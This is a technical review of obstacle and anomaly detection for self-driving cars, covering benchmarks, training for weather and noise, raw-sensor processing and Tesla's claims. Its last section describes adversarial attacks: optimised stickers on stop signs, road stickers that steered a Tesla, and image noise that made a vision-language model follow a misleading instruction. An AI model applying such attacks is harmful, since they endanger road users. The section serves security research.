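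A pixel that no mask strongly covers gets a high score. If the road mask covers a barrel pixel with a strength of 0.1 and the other masks barely cover it, the score is about 0.9. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track, a mask-based method called RbA reached an AP of 86% without training on any examples of anomalies. That is three times the AP of the simple pixel score, but RbA also uses a newer network, so masks may not account for all of the gain.

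Masks have their own weaknesses. If one car mask covers both the silver panel and the car ahead, the whole region looks normal. Discussing results on Indian roads, Vojíř and colleagues note that masks can also miss thin objects completely. When trained on Cityscapes and scored only on the road area of ordinary Indian images, RbA had an FPR95 of 69% at best, compared with 5% for PixOOD. A mask-based system might miss a chain across a driveway, like those that Waymo's cars hit.

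### Training with pasted-in objects

Engineers can also show the network some unknown objects during training. In outlier exposure, they cut objects out of a general photo collection such as COCO, paste them into street scenes and train the network to be uncertain about them. One version rewards the network for spreading its probability evenly across the categories. With 19 categories, an even spread gives a score of 1 − 1/19, or about 0.95.

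Chan and colleagues found that this version had by far the highest AP on the anomaly track, at 85%. The best method without such examples reached 52%. The benefit has since shrunk as networks have improved. Outlier exposure raises RbA's AP on that track from 86% to 94%, but it adds almost nothing to a newer method, UNO, which already scores 96% using artificial anomalies not taken from real photographs.

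Vojíř and colleagues object that using any stand-in for unknown objects means assuming what they will look like, which defeats the purpose of anomaly detection. Pasting can also leave clues such as unnatural edges and mismatched lighting. Fishyscapes Static, a second test set in that benchmark, consists of objects pasted onto Cityscapes images, so a network trained on pasted objects may do better there than on a real road.

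### Comparing regions with text

Vision-language models have learned from a far wider range of objects than any driving dataset contains. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, can measure how closely an image patch matches a phrase such as "a photo of a car". *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP to reduce false alarms in sky and vegetation. The method trains part of a mask-based network so that its features match CLIP's text descriptions of the known categories, then combines the text match with the detector's own confidence.

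Yan and Elger use CLIP without any training and restrict the search to the road. Their software traces the outline of the mask that normally covers the road and fills it in. Any gap that this closes is a candidate obstacle. CLIP compares each gap with descriptions of the 19 known categories and, optionally, with phrases such as "an unexpected object on the road". The software treats a gap as normal if a known category matches with a confidence above 0.8, and otherwise marks it as an anomaly.

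On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, this method reached an AP of 67%, or 75% with the extra phrases, compared with 17% for the mask-based method it builds on. Yan and Elger describe 75% as the highest AP of any method, but their comparison leaves out UNO, which reaches 82% with outlier exposure in the PixOOD paper's results. Among methods that need no retraining, 75% is still a strong result. The software identifies the road mask by its position in one network's list of queries, so engineers would have to find that position again after retraining.

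The CLIP check is a poor fit for the silver panel because it is meant to discard patches that resemble known objects, and a car door closely resembles a car. If the gap in the road mask includes both the panel and the silver car, the patch will mostly show a car. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) criticizes vision-language models more generally for having no explicit way to judge whether an object belongs where it is.

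### Lost and Found: testing for upright surfaces

Geometric methods don't use object categories. In *Lost and Found* (2016), Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues used a pair of cameras to decide whether each small patch of the image showed a road-like surface or an upright one. They also published the first public dataset devoted mainly to lost cargo and other small road hazards, with 112 video sequences and 37 types of obstacle.

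Their method is a statistical test between two hypotheses. Under the free-space hypothesis, the patch lies on a plane tilted no more than 25° from horizontal. Under the obstacle hypothesis, it lies on a plane within 45° of facing the camera. For each hypothesis, the software finds the plane that best predicts how the patch from the left image should look in the right image. It reports an obstacle if

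ln p(images | best upright plane) − ln p(images | best road-like plane) > ln γ

Here p is the likelihood of the two images given that plane, and γ is the threshold. If the noise is Gaussian, the test compares two sums of squared brightness errors. If the upright plane predicts the right-hand image much better, the patch is probably an obstacle.

The two predictions differ only slightly. All rows of an upright object shift by the same amount between the images, while on a flat road the higher rows show more distant asphalt and shift less. Pinggera and colleagues' cameras were 21 cm apart and had a focal length of 2,300 pixels, so an object 20 metres away shifts by about 24 pixels. If the cameras are 1.4 metres above the road, the predictions for the top of an object 5 cm high at that distance differ by only 0.9 pixels. For an object 15 cm high at 90 metres, they differ by 0.6 pixels.

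The method detected objects as low as 5 cm at 20 metres, with a low rate of false alarms per pixel. A car travelling at about 46 km/h can stop within that distance on a dry road. A faster version, run at reduced resolution, took 50 milliseconds per image, a tenth of the original time. When the researchers gave every obstacle equal weight, the method covered about 40% of an obstacle's pixels at an average of three false detections per frame. Later stages would have to filter out these false detections, because a car that braked for each one would be unusable.

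Testing each patch separately also meant the method did not need an accurate model of the whole road. In one scene where the road's slope had two kinks, it found a tyre that the other methods missed. None of the methods found a low piece of square timber in the same scene. The test also needs visible texture, so it gives no result for a plain patch. A scratch or a door handle could let it confirm that the silver panel is upright, but where the panel's colour exactly matches the car behind it, the cameras have no edge to compare.

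Occupancy networks, a newer geometric approach, divide the space around the car into small cells and estimate whether each cell is filled, whatever the object is. An overturned boat can fill many cells even if the software cannot name it. Small debris is harder to detect. If cells are 40 cm high, an object 15 cm high fills less than half of one, and the network may merge it with the road. Occupancy networks also learn from data, so they may still fail to recognise unusual shapes even though they do not rely on category names.

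### LARAD: familiar objects in the wrong place

Geometric methods find an object from its shape and position, while most anomaly scores rely on its appearance. Mu and colleagues argue that pasted-in objects make this reliance worse. An object from COCO has its own colours, grain and lighting, so a network can learn to flag unfamiliar texture without learning that a lane should be empty. They call this texture bias and say it makes networks miss traffic cones and rubbish bins, which are harmless at the roadside but dangerous in a lane. Huang and colleagues make a similar point about a fallen tree, which is a hazard because it lies across the road, even though "vegetation" is a known category.

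To counter texture bias, Mu and colleagues made a training set called Logic-6K from Cityscapes images. They pasted background objects that do not belong on the road at random places in the road area. People then removed images with floating objects or impossible perspective, which left more than 6,000. The pasted objects have the same texture and lighting as the rest of the dataset, so their position is the main clue that something is wrong.

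LARAD adds a second branch to an existing mask-based network and leaves the original network unchanged. It processes an image in four steps:

1. The original network segments the image, and the software calculates 1 minus the highest category probability for each pixel.
2. The second branch passes information between neighbouring patches, so that the description of each patch includes its surroundings.
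3. A new set of queries looks for anomalies, but these queries can read only patches with a score above 0.1.
4. The new queries produce the final anomaly masks.

The third step reduces false alarms in the background, but it could cause LARAD to miss the silver panel. It would hide the panel's patches, which have a score of 0.04, from the new queries. Some information could still reach the queries through neighbouring patches, for example if the network is uncertain about the panel's lower edge. The training images may not help much either. Mu and colleagues name only one source category, "static", which is the Cityscapes label for miscellaneous fixed objects outside the 19 scored categories. The original network has no category for these objects, so it is more likely to be uncertain about them than about a car door.

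On RoadAnomaly, an older set of 60 images, adding Logic-6K to the training data raised AP from 92.1% to 94.1%. Removing the exchange between neighbouring patches lowered it to 92.3%, and replacing the score map with a uniform one lowered it to 93.3%. Each part helped, but the results are weak evidence about texture bias because RoadAnomaly mostly shows unfamiliar objects, such as animals, rocks and debris, and Logic-6K also gave the network thousands of extra images. A direct test would compare familiar objects at the roadside with the same objects in a lane, but Mu and colleagues do not report one.

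LARAD is fast enough to be practical, taking 0.073 seconds per image on a high-end graphics card. A car at 30 m/s travels about two metres in that time. LARAD still produces false alarms for unfamiliar scenery, including a carriage and distant mountains.

### Why LARAD and PixOOD change places

Mu and colleagues report that LARAD outperforms PixOOD on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track, with an average precision of 96.6% against 68.9%. PixOOD does better on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, with 93.6% against 77.8%. They attribute LARAD's lower score there to its reliance on layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles.

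Much of the reversal probably comes from the two groups scoring different areas of the image. Vojíř and colleagues' 93.6% covers only road pixels. Over the whole image, their best version reaches 69.4%, below LARAD. Mu and colleagues don't say which area they scored, but their figures for RbA and UNO are much closer to the PixOOD paper's whole-image results than to its road-only ones. The PixOOD paper also includes a newer version that does better on the anomaly track.

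| Test and area scored | LARAD, AP | LARAD, FPR95 | PixOOD, AP | PixOOD, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly track, whole image | 96.6% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 25.0% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, whole image (probably, for LARAD) | 77.8% | 11.6% | 69.4% | 4.8% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, road only | Not reported | Not reported | 93.6% | 0.5% |

LARAD therefore appears to lead on AP in both tests. PixOOD still has the lower FPR95 on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, so Mu and colleagues' explanation may be partly right. To flag 95% of the anomalous pixels, a method has to include the faintest and smallest objects, and LARAD produces more false alarms than PixOOD at that level.

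The two tests measure different abilities. On the anomaly track, the average object covers 4.1% of the image, or about 38,000 pixels in a typical picture, and the scenes come from around the world. A method therefore scores well if it outlines large objects fully and accepts unfamiliar but normal scenery. PixOOD loses points for flagging mountains and cars that look unlike those in Cityscapes. In Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the average object covers 0.13% of the image, or about 2,700 pixels, and the German streets closely resemble the training data, so a method scores well if it is sensitive to small objects. This test is more relevant to motorway debris, but its average object is still more than five times as large as the tread in a telephoto image at 100 metres.

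Neither test covers the full range of driving conditions. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises the original Lost and Found data for being too similar to Cityscapes and for counting children and bicycles as anomalies, although both appear in the Cityscapes training images. It proposes a benchmark with more varied weather and scenes. Researchers could also use this benchmark to test whether training for noise and bad weather helps models detect unknown objects.

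### What video adds

All the anomaly scores described so far use one image at a time, so they can flag an object in one frame and miss it in the next. In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) compared nine single-image methods with four video methods. Their best video method, CC-SAM2, adapts SAM 2, a general segmentation model that keeps a memory of earlier frames. Its FPR95 on the Lost and Found videos was 6.2%, against 22.8% for the best single-image method.

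Much of CC-SAM2's improvement may come from SAM 2's broad training rather than from its use of video, since the other three video methods had FPR95s between 27% and 58%, all worse than the best single-image method. CC-SAM2 was worse than the best single-image method at matching whole objects, scoring 15% against 47% on a measure that combines missed and false objects, where 100% is perfect.

The evidence for using video is stronger on long recordings. Rai and colleagues assembled 12 sequences from China, averaging almost 1,200 frames each, in which the obstacles include traffic cones, poles and bins on the road. The three video methods they tested had FPR95s of 4% to 30%, compared with 65% for the better of two single-image methods. But no method had an AP above about 2%, because the obstacles cover so little of the image that even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false detections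 than correct ones. These sequences come closer to the problem LARAD addresses, familiar objects in the wrong place, but Mu and colleagues did not test LARAD on them.

Using more frames did not help either. On another video dataset, CC-SAM2's AP fell from 65% with two frames to 43% with four and 17% with eight. The frames were about a third of a second apart. A car at motorway speed travels roughly 10 metres in that time, so an object can change greatly in size and position from one frame to the next. Rai and colleagues expect longer sequences to help at higher frame rates. At 25 frames per second, the car would move only 1.2 metres between frames.

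## Training perception for noise, weather and weak contrast

Most driving data show ordinary roads in good light, so a network may have hardly any examples of tyre tread on wet asphalt at night. Engineers can collect such scenes from cars on the road, simulate them, or corrupt ordinary images to resemble them. They can also clean up degraded images before detection, or train on the sensor's raw data. These methods can help a network use a weak signal better, but they cannot restore a difference the sensor never recorded.

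### Collecting rare cases from a fleet

Tesla's cars produce far more video than the company can store, so software chooses which clips to keep. According to *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), a talk by the head of Tesla's AI team, the software can keep a clip when it meets a fixed rule, when a small network recognises a particular kind of scene, or when events differ from what the driving network predicted. The clips come from the same cameras the finished system will use, so their noise and lens effects are realistic.

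Something still has to trigger the software to keep a clip. If a driver swerves around a silver panel, the swerve differs from the predicted path and the software keeps the clip. If the driver doesn't notice the panel and drives straight over it, and the network also predicted a straight path, the software may discard the clip. Fleet data could therefore be scarcest for objects that are hard for both people and cameras to detect.

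Fleets also have to drive very long distances to record rare combinations. If a car encountered a loose door panel once every million kilometres, and one in fifty of those encounters happened on a wet night, a fleet would need to drive 50 million kilometres, on average, per example. *Asset Harvester* (2026) gets more use out of each example by turning objects in driving logs into 3D models that engineers can place in a simulator.

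### Simulating them: the AVOID dataset

A simulator lets engineers choose the object, weather and time of day, and it labels every pixel automatically. For *AVOID*, Jeong, Song and colleagues (2025) placed 45 objects, including a suitcase, a nightstand and a cow, on roads in the CARLA driving simulator. They recorded 21,403 frames under 42 combinations of weather and daylight. They used 39 of the objects for training and validation and kept the other six for the final test.

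The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true obstacles overlap divided by the total area they cover together. The table gives obstacle IoU for four of the 23 networks tested.

| Network | Validation, familiar obstacles | Test, new obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| ESANet (colour and depth) | 87.9% | 48.8% |
| PSPNet | 71.9% | 47.4% |
| BiSeNet | 64.6% | 51.2% |
| ERFNet | 55.8% | 30.6% |

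ESANet led by a wide margin on familiar obstacles but fell behind BiSeNet on new ones, so a validation score does not reliably predict which network will best handle an unknown object. The new obstacles may not explain all of ESANet's drop, since the test also used different virtual towns and the network's average over all 17 categories fell from 65% to 42%.

AVOID is less useful for distant debris. Each camera has 320 pixels across a 60-degree field of view, so an object 15 cm high is less than one pixel tall at 50 metres. Jeong and colleagues set the simulator's fog to zero and did not test the networks on real roads.

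Networks trained on simulated images often do worse on real ones. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes this synthetic-to-real gap to differences in objects, backgrounds, environmental conditions and sensor characteristics. A common remedy is to train on simulated images, then fine-tune on real ones. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) used the CARLA simulator to train a system for roadside cameras and found that fine-tuning was essential for high accuracy.

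Tesla instead uses a neural network as a simulator. It generates video for all eight cameras from past video and a chosen steering or braking action, and Elluswamy says it can train on any kind of driving. Generated images may look more realistic than CARLA's, but looking realistic is not enough to make them reliable training data for detecting faint debris. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026), which used an image generator to add road debris to drone footage, warns that a generator may change the geometry or image statistics of the real frame it starts from. If it smooths the asphalt around a piece of debris, a detector trained on the image could learn to look for the smoothing.

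### Synthetic debris on real highways

In *FBENet*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how well training on synthetic debris transfers to real photographs. They pasted bricks, paper boxes and rocks onto highway images, matched the colours, smoothed the edges and discarded unconvincing results by hand. They then trained a small detector, YOLO11n, and their own modified version, FBENet. The scores below are mean average precision (mAP) over the three categories, where a detection counts as correct if its box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true one.

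| Test images | YOLO11n | FBENet |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.834 | 0.862 |
| 20 real images, after fine-tuning on 90 others | 0.598 | 0.648 |
| 110 real images in five rounds, each testing a different fifth after fine-tuning on the rest | 0.412 | 0.420 |

FBENet's score on real images is less than half its synthetic score in the five-round test, even after fine-tuning. That test is more reliable than the one with 20 images, which contained only five paper boxes. FBENet scored 0.995 on the boxes and 0.290 on the rocks, and the average gives each category equal weight, so those five boxes raised it considerably. FBENet's 0.008 advantage over YOLO11n in the five-round test is much smaller than the variation between rounds.

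The synthetic score may be too high. Chen and colleagues describe adding altered copies of images to the dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, so copies of the same image could be in both. The pasted objects were also large, at 15% to 45% of the image's width, while the 60 cm tread at 100 metres covers about 0.3% of the width of the wide camera's image. The study does not include a detector trained on real images alone, so its results don't show how much the synthetic data helped.

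### Corrupting ordinary images

The easiest option is to alter existing images, for example by adding noise, blur, rain or darkness, while keeping the original labels. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) notes that networks trained only on clean data can lose more than half their accuracy under natural corruptions. Simple alterations can help a network handle simple variation. In *Real-time detection of rare roadside obstacles using YOLOv8-n in autonomous vehicles*, Liu, Tanveer and colleagues (2026) flipped, rotated and changed the brightness of images of cones, barrels and fallen trees, and reached an mAP of 98.1%. They apparently trained and tested on images from the same pool of public datasets, which is much easier than detecting new debris on a new road.

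Images corrupted for training have to follow the physics of the sensor and the weather. Fog removes more contrast from distant objects than from near ones, so fading the whole image equally is unrealistic. Noise is harder to imitate because the camera processes the sensor's signal in several steps to produce the finished image. According to *FreqAdapt* (2026), the image processor fills in missing colours, adjusts white balance and tone, removes noise, sharpens edges and applies gamma correction, a curve that brightens dark areas.

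Suppose a pixel holds 10,000 electrons when full. A shaded patch of road at 100 electrons has noise of about 10 electrons, and a sunlit patch at 5,000 has about 71. Gamma correction makes the two noise levels similar, at roughly 1.5 and 1.2 grey levels in an 8-bit image. Tone mapping then brightens the shadows and amplifies their noise again. Adding noise of the same strength across the finished image does not reproduce this pattern.

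The larger difference is that processing spreads each pixel's error to its neighbours. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, averaging the tread's 30 pixels reduces it by a factor of 5.5. If each error covers about four pixels, the factor is only 2.7, and the resulting blotches can themselves look like small objects. A network trained with independent noise learns to ignore fine grain, but it may still fail on the blotchy noise in real night images.

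A better method is to undo the processing steps, add noise to the estimated raw image and process it again. *RAWild* (2026) describes research that measured a sensor's shot noise, read noise, row noise (errors shared by a whole row of pixels) and rounding error to make such images realistic. Undoing the processing still cannot restore highlights that the processor turned to solid white.

### Which corruptions hurt most

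In *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested networks that combine six cameras with a 32-beam lidar. They trained on clean nuScenes data and simulated the corruptions only for testing. Their network separates information the two sensors share from information only one provides, so that a damaged input from one sensor does less harm to the other's. The table compares its mAP with that of BEVFusion, the network it builds on. The weather and blur results are for the heaviest of three severity levels.

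| Condition | BEVFusion | Ding and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 68.5 | 69.5 |
| Low light, camera only | 62.0 | 62.3 |
| Fog, lidar only | 63.3 | 65.6 |
| Fog, both sensors | 58.9 | 63.9 |
| Snow, both sensors | 56.4 | 58.4 |
| Motion blur, both sensors | 50.8 | 52.8 |
| 4 of 32 lidar beams left | 47.3 | 55.3 |
| Lidar view cut from 360° to 120° | 22.0 | 29.6 |
| 1 lidar beam left | 11.3 | 22.8 |

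Losing lidar data reduced performance far more than fog or snow did. With only one lidar beam left, BEVFusion lost over 80% of its score even though all six cameras worked normally, which suggests that it had learned to depend on lidar. Low light reduced its score by less than a tenth, probably for the same reason.

Cameras without lidar are much more sensitive to darkness. *RayD3D* (2026) trained a camera-only network, BEVDet, on eight corruptions and tested it on the same eight. BEVDet kept 94% of its clean score in fog and 81% in snow, but only 55% in low light and 53% when frames were missing. Using lidar to teach the network depth during training raised the low-light figure to 62%. The remaining loss is hard to remove with more training, because a camera captures few photons in the dark.

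Training on a specific fault helps with that fault. When Ding and colleagues trained their network on restricted lidar views, its score at 120° rose from 29.6 to 45.2, about twice the gain that the network's new design had brought over BEVFusion. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained lidar detectors on equal numbers of clean and corrupted frames. On corrupted data, accuracy improved in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset, detector and category. The exception was one detector's score for pedestrians, which was already very poor. The test combined six corruptions into a single score, so it does not show which of them the detectors handled better.

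There is much less evidence that training on one corruption helps with another. The table shows gains for Ding and colleagues' network on corruptions it had never encountered, but those gains came from its design, not from corrupted training data. *RESBev* (2026) measures transfer by holding some corruptions out of training. It trains on fog, brightness, lost frames and two deliberate attacks, then also tests on snow, noise, darkness, camera failure and another attack. Some transfer is plausible, since training on either blur or noise makes a network rely less on fine texture. But neither reproduces the look of road spray, and nuScenes mostly tests the detection of familiar road users, so a higher score there may not mean better detection of torn rubber.

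### Restoring the image before detection

A restoration network is trained to turn a degraded image into a clean one, so engineers can use an existing detector without retraining it. This helps most when the degradation is severe. *Compositional-Degradation UAV Image Restoration* (2026) tested a fixed detector on drone images. The detector's mAP fell from 0.54 on clean images to 0.10 on degraded ones, and the best restoration raised it to 0.25, recovering about a third of the loss.

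A cleaner image can also produce a worse detection. In one *TaskGuard* (2026) example, restoring a noisy image recovered three missed objects, but in another, removing rain changed a correct detection of a cow to a more confident, incorrect detection of a horse. TaskGuard therefore predicts whether a restored image will help the detector and otherwise keeps the original. *REVIVE* (2026), which repairs images from vandalised car cameras, found that two classical repair methods made images more similar to the originals but recovered only modestly more detections.

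Denoising networks, like edge-preserving filters, can erase faint debris. Developers typically train them to minimise the average error over all pixels. Where debris differs from the road by 2 electrons and the noise is 10 electrons, plain asphalt is nearly always the best guess. The tread covers 30 of the wide camera's 8.3 million pixels, so erasing it barely changes the average error. The denoised image looks better, but the detector can no longer find the tread.

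Training the two networks together reduces this conflict because the restoration network also learns from the detector's errors. *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025) reports that its joint method beat others by 2 to 3 points of mAP on hazy and dark images. The restoration network still has only the information about the road that the degraded image contains. A detector trained directly on degraded images could in principle learn to use the same information without the risk that an extra step adds.

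### Training on raw sensor data

Training on raw sensor data skips most or all of the camera's image processing. According to *Dark-ISP* (2025), raw data preserve scene brightness and noise characteristics that ordinary images lose through processing and reduced bit depth. On a dark road with a signal of 100 electrons per pixel, a 2% difference between debris and the road is only 0.3 grey levels in an 8-bit image. Noise makes some pixels round up and others round down, so their average still reflects the difference. If the processor removes the noise before rounding, the debris and the road can end up with the same value.

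Using raw sensor data does not always improve detection. *RAWild* cites a 2017 study in which skipping most processing steps saved power but only preserved the accuracy of vision networks. Large labelled datasets mostly contain processed images. Raw values also depend on the sensor, so a network may need retraining when the camera changes.

### Tesla's "direct photon count"

In April 2025, an analyst asked Musk how cameras would cope with sun glare, fog and dust. According to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Musk replied that glare "does not blind the camera" because Tesla uses a "direct photon count" and bypasses the image processor. He added that a car can drive almost straight at the sun and can see in what looks like "the blackest of night". The Taiwanese technology site KOCPC reports that in May 2026 he posted an ordinary image beside a "photon count reconstruction"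 in which houses, trees and vehicles were clearly visible.

The name is misleading if Tesla uses ordinary image sensors, which do not count photons one by one. Musk's description matches training on raw data. A pair of images shows that the raw data can contain more detail, but not how often the system misses an obstacle. In July 2025, Tesla gave US regulators a presentation with data from low-visibility conditions, but its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked NHTSA not to release it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) notes that the agency did not know when Tesla had deployed the change or which cars had it.

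Raw data can recover some of the detail that glare hides. Suppose a pixel can hold 10,000 electrons and the image processor turns everything above 5,000 white. A trailer at 7,000 electrons and the sky behind it at 7,700 both come out white in the finished image, but in the raw data they differ by 700 electrons, about eight times the noise of a single pixel. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD AI Demonstrates Superhuman Vision Through Blinding Sun Glare* (2026) describes this kind of recovery, saying that ordinary processing turns bright areas solid white.

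At twice the exposure, the trailer and the sky would produce 14,000 and 15,400 electrons, but both pixels saturate at 10,000, so their raw values are identical too. A network can only infer what is there from neighbouring pixels or earlier frames. Only a shorter exposure, a darker filter or a sensor with more capacity would have kept the difference. Using raw data also does not remove the shot noise from sunlight scattered inside the lens or add photons at night.

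Owners' reports suggest that glare remains a problem. InsideEVs' *'All This Just For a Waymo To Drive Better'* describes "check camera" warnings in direct sun despite clean lenses, and one owner's account of a car misreading a traffic light in glare. These reports are anecdotal, and the cars may not have had the new processing. Musk later said that low light limits Tesla's robotaxis at night, which is stronger evidence that bypassing the image processor has not solved the problem of darkness.

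### Can end-to-end training handle rare objects?

Elluswamy argues that a large end-to-end network doesn't need a category for every object. If human drivers steer around ladders, mattresses and loose panels, the network can learn to avoid things that block a lane without naming them. The network also avoids a narrow interface between perception and planning, where a detector's uncertainty can get lost. A faint object could then make the car slow down a little, even if a separate detector would have rejected the object as below its threshold.

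Elluswamy's examples include a car waiting for the last of several chickens to cross and another reversing to go around stationary geese. In a third, the car ahead spins on a highway, and the Tesla brakes at about 4 m/s² before the spinning car hits a barrier and bounces back. These cases show that the network can respond sensibly to unusual scenes, but Tesla chose them, and Elluswamy does not say how often the network fails in similar scenes.

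The training signal is also weak. Elluswamy estimates that a network must reduce about two billion tokens (the units of data it processes) from 30 seconds of input to roughly two, the next steering and acceleration commands. The commands for a swerve around a faint strip of rubber do not identify the few pixels that mattered, so the network may learn to associate the swerve with something else. Elluswamy acknowledges this risk but argues that selecting the right fleet data prevents such false correlations. *DriveSuprim* (2025) points out that driving data contain too many simple trajectories, which makes harder manoeuvres difficult to learn.

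Failures on the road count against the strongest version of the argument. In August 2026, a Tesla running FSD v14.1 Lite did not slow for a fallen tree at night, and the driver had to brake. Williams, in *Tesla's FSD Lite Seems To Have A Hard Time Seeing Trees*, reports that the driver tried the same spot three more times with the same result. The repeated failures suggest a consistent weakness rather than random noise in one frame. But the car had an older computer and 1.2-megapixel cameras, compared with 5 megapixels on newer cars, so the failure may be weak evidence about Tesla's latest system.

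Progress is hard to measure because serious failures are rare. A Tesla executive said on the April 2025 call that test cars in Austin could go many days without a critical intervention, so the team could not easily tell from driving whether a new version was better. Tesla therefore replays old failures in its learned simulator. In one replay, a newer network starts to move away from a pedestrian much earlier than the old one did. Engineers can do this for every recorded failure, but a panel that neither the driver nor the network noticed may never have been recorded as one.

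## Handling objects whose appearance misleads, by accident or design

More light, better training and raw sensor data all help a system detect real objects, but they do not help it recognize that a sharp picture of an object, such as the cyclist on the back of a van, is only a picture. A clearer image may even make the picture more convincing.

### Accidental look-alikes

According to MIT Technology Review, the simulation company Cognata found the van case by running image-recognition software on data from an ordinary camera. The software identified the picture correctly, because those pixels do show cyclists. In typical training photographs, almost every cyclist-shaped group of pixels is a person on a bicycle, so training does little to teach a detector the difference between a person and a print. The planner, however, needs information about whether a solid body occupies a particular place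 on the road. A single image may not be enough to determine this, because a half-size cyclist printed on a van 10 metres away covers the same pixels as a real cyclist at 20 metres.

Road signs are harder, because a real sign is also a flat picture. Andy Weedman's Tesla Model 3 kept braking on the same stretch of road for no obvious reason. According to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*, the cause was a billboard with a picture of a stop sign, reminding drivers to stop for school buses. The software correctly identified the stop sign, but not its size or position, or that it did not apply to the car. A stop sign printed 3 metres wide on a billboard 80 metres away looks as large as an ordinary 75 cm sign at 20 metres.

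Even a genuine sign can cause this kind of error. The Drive's *Teslas Can Be Tricked Into Stopping Too Early by Bigger Stop Signs* describes owners whose cars stopped well short of junctions. If software assumes that every stop sign is 75 cm wide, it will estimate that a 90 cm sign 30 metres away is only 25 metres away.

In other cases, the object only loosely resembles a traffic sign or light, and the software misidentifies it. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020) records a car that slowed and stopped for the restaurant's logo. Schrader's *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light* (2020) describes a car that mistook the round red letters on a "Coop" flag for a stop light. Levin's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* reports that a year later, a Tesla mistook a yellow moon for a traffic light. Owners' videos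 like these show that such errors happen but not how often, and the software is now several generations old.

All of these look-alikes caused unnecessary braking, but failing to brake for a real obstacle is more dangerous. Jalopnik's *Drivers Call Cops After Being Fooled By A Sticker* describes a 2025 test in which Tesla's driver-assistance software drove into a wall painted to look like the road ahead. People make similar mistakes. The same article reports that in May 2026 several drivers in Macon, Missouri, called the police about what looked like a man standing in the back of a moving trailer but was actually a sticker.

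Reflections cause a different problem because they can have depth. Suppose a mirrored shopfront stands 20 metres from the car and reflects a van parked 15 metres in front of the glass. A laser pulse that bounces off the glass, hits the van and returns the same way travels as far as one reflected by an object 35 metres away, so the lidar places a van behind the shopfront. A pair of cameras makes the same error because a flat mirror forms its image at that same point. Comparing the camera with the lidar therefore wouldn't expose the reflection, although it would expose a printed picture of a van. Curved or moving mirrors are less predictable. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball.

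### How an adversarial object differs from noise

During training, software adjusts a network's internal values to reduce its errors on a set of images. An adversarial attack leaves the network alone and adjusts the object to increase the errors. In general terms, it looks for the change δ, within some size limit, that maximises

average over viewing conditions of error(view of the object with change δ)

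The average is included because a moving car sees an object from many positions. A car approaching at 11 m/s takes about four seconds to get from 50 metres to 7 metres away, during which a camera running at 25 frames per second records about 100 images. Over those images, the object appears to grow about sevenfold and the viewing angle changes. Shadows may also cross the object, and the camera's exposure may shift. A pattern that works in only one image hides the object for just 1/25 of a second.

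Random noise can also change a detector's output, but typically by much less than deliberate changes of the same size. Suppose a detector's score is the sum of contributions from 10,000 pixels, and changing any pixel by one grey level moves the score one unit up or down. Random changes mostly cancel, so they typically move the score by √10,000, or 100 units, while changes chosen to push it the same way move it by 10,000. Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but experiments show a similar gap. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), a traffic cone with an optimised shape went undetected in all 100 test scenes, while random deformations of about the same average size hid it in 8.

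The optimised change depends heavily on the network it was made for. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) added faint optimised noise to images given to Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available vision-language model. The model then followed a misleading instruction in 94% of cases. Noise made the same way worked on GPT-4o in about 1% of cases. An attacker who cannot inspect a car's software therefore has to rely on a pattern made for a public model also working on the car.

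### From altered stop signs to commercial cars

The best-known physical attack used black and white stickers on a real stop sign. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports that a network misread the sign as the attackers intended in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. That network was a classifier, which only has to name a sign, whereas a car needs a detector, which must also find the sign in the whole scene. Other researchers soon replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts several years of alternating claims that physical attacks worked and that they failed under realistic conditions.

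Two attacks reported in 2019 worked on real cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently misled one commercial car's sign reader. Schneier (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, describes how Keen Security Lab used small stickers on the road to steer a Tesla into the oncoming lane. Each attack involved only one manufacturer's system, so neither result shows how widely such attacks would work.

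Wang, Xie and colleagues tested that directly in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference. They drove four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 at 5 mph past stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs on a car park roof in bright sun. They rebuilt three published attacks meant to hide a sign, including one from the group behind the 2018 stickers, and created the patterns using two public detectors. They ran each of the 30 resulting combinations of car, sign, attack and detector three times.

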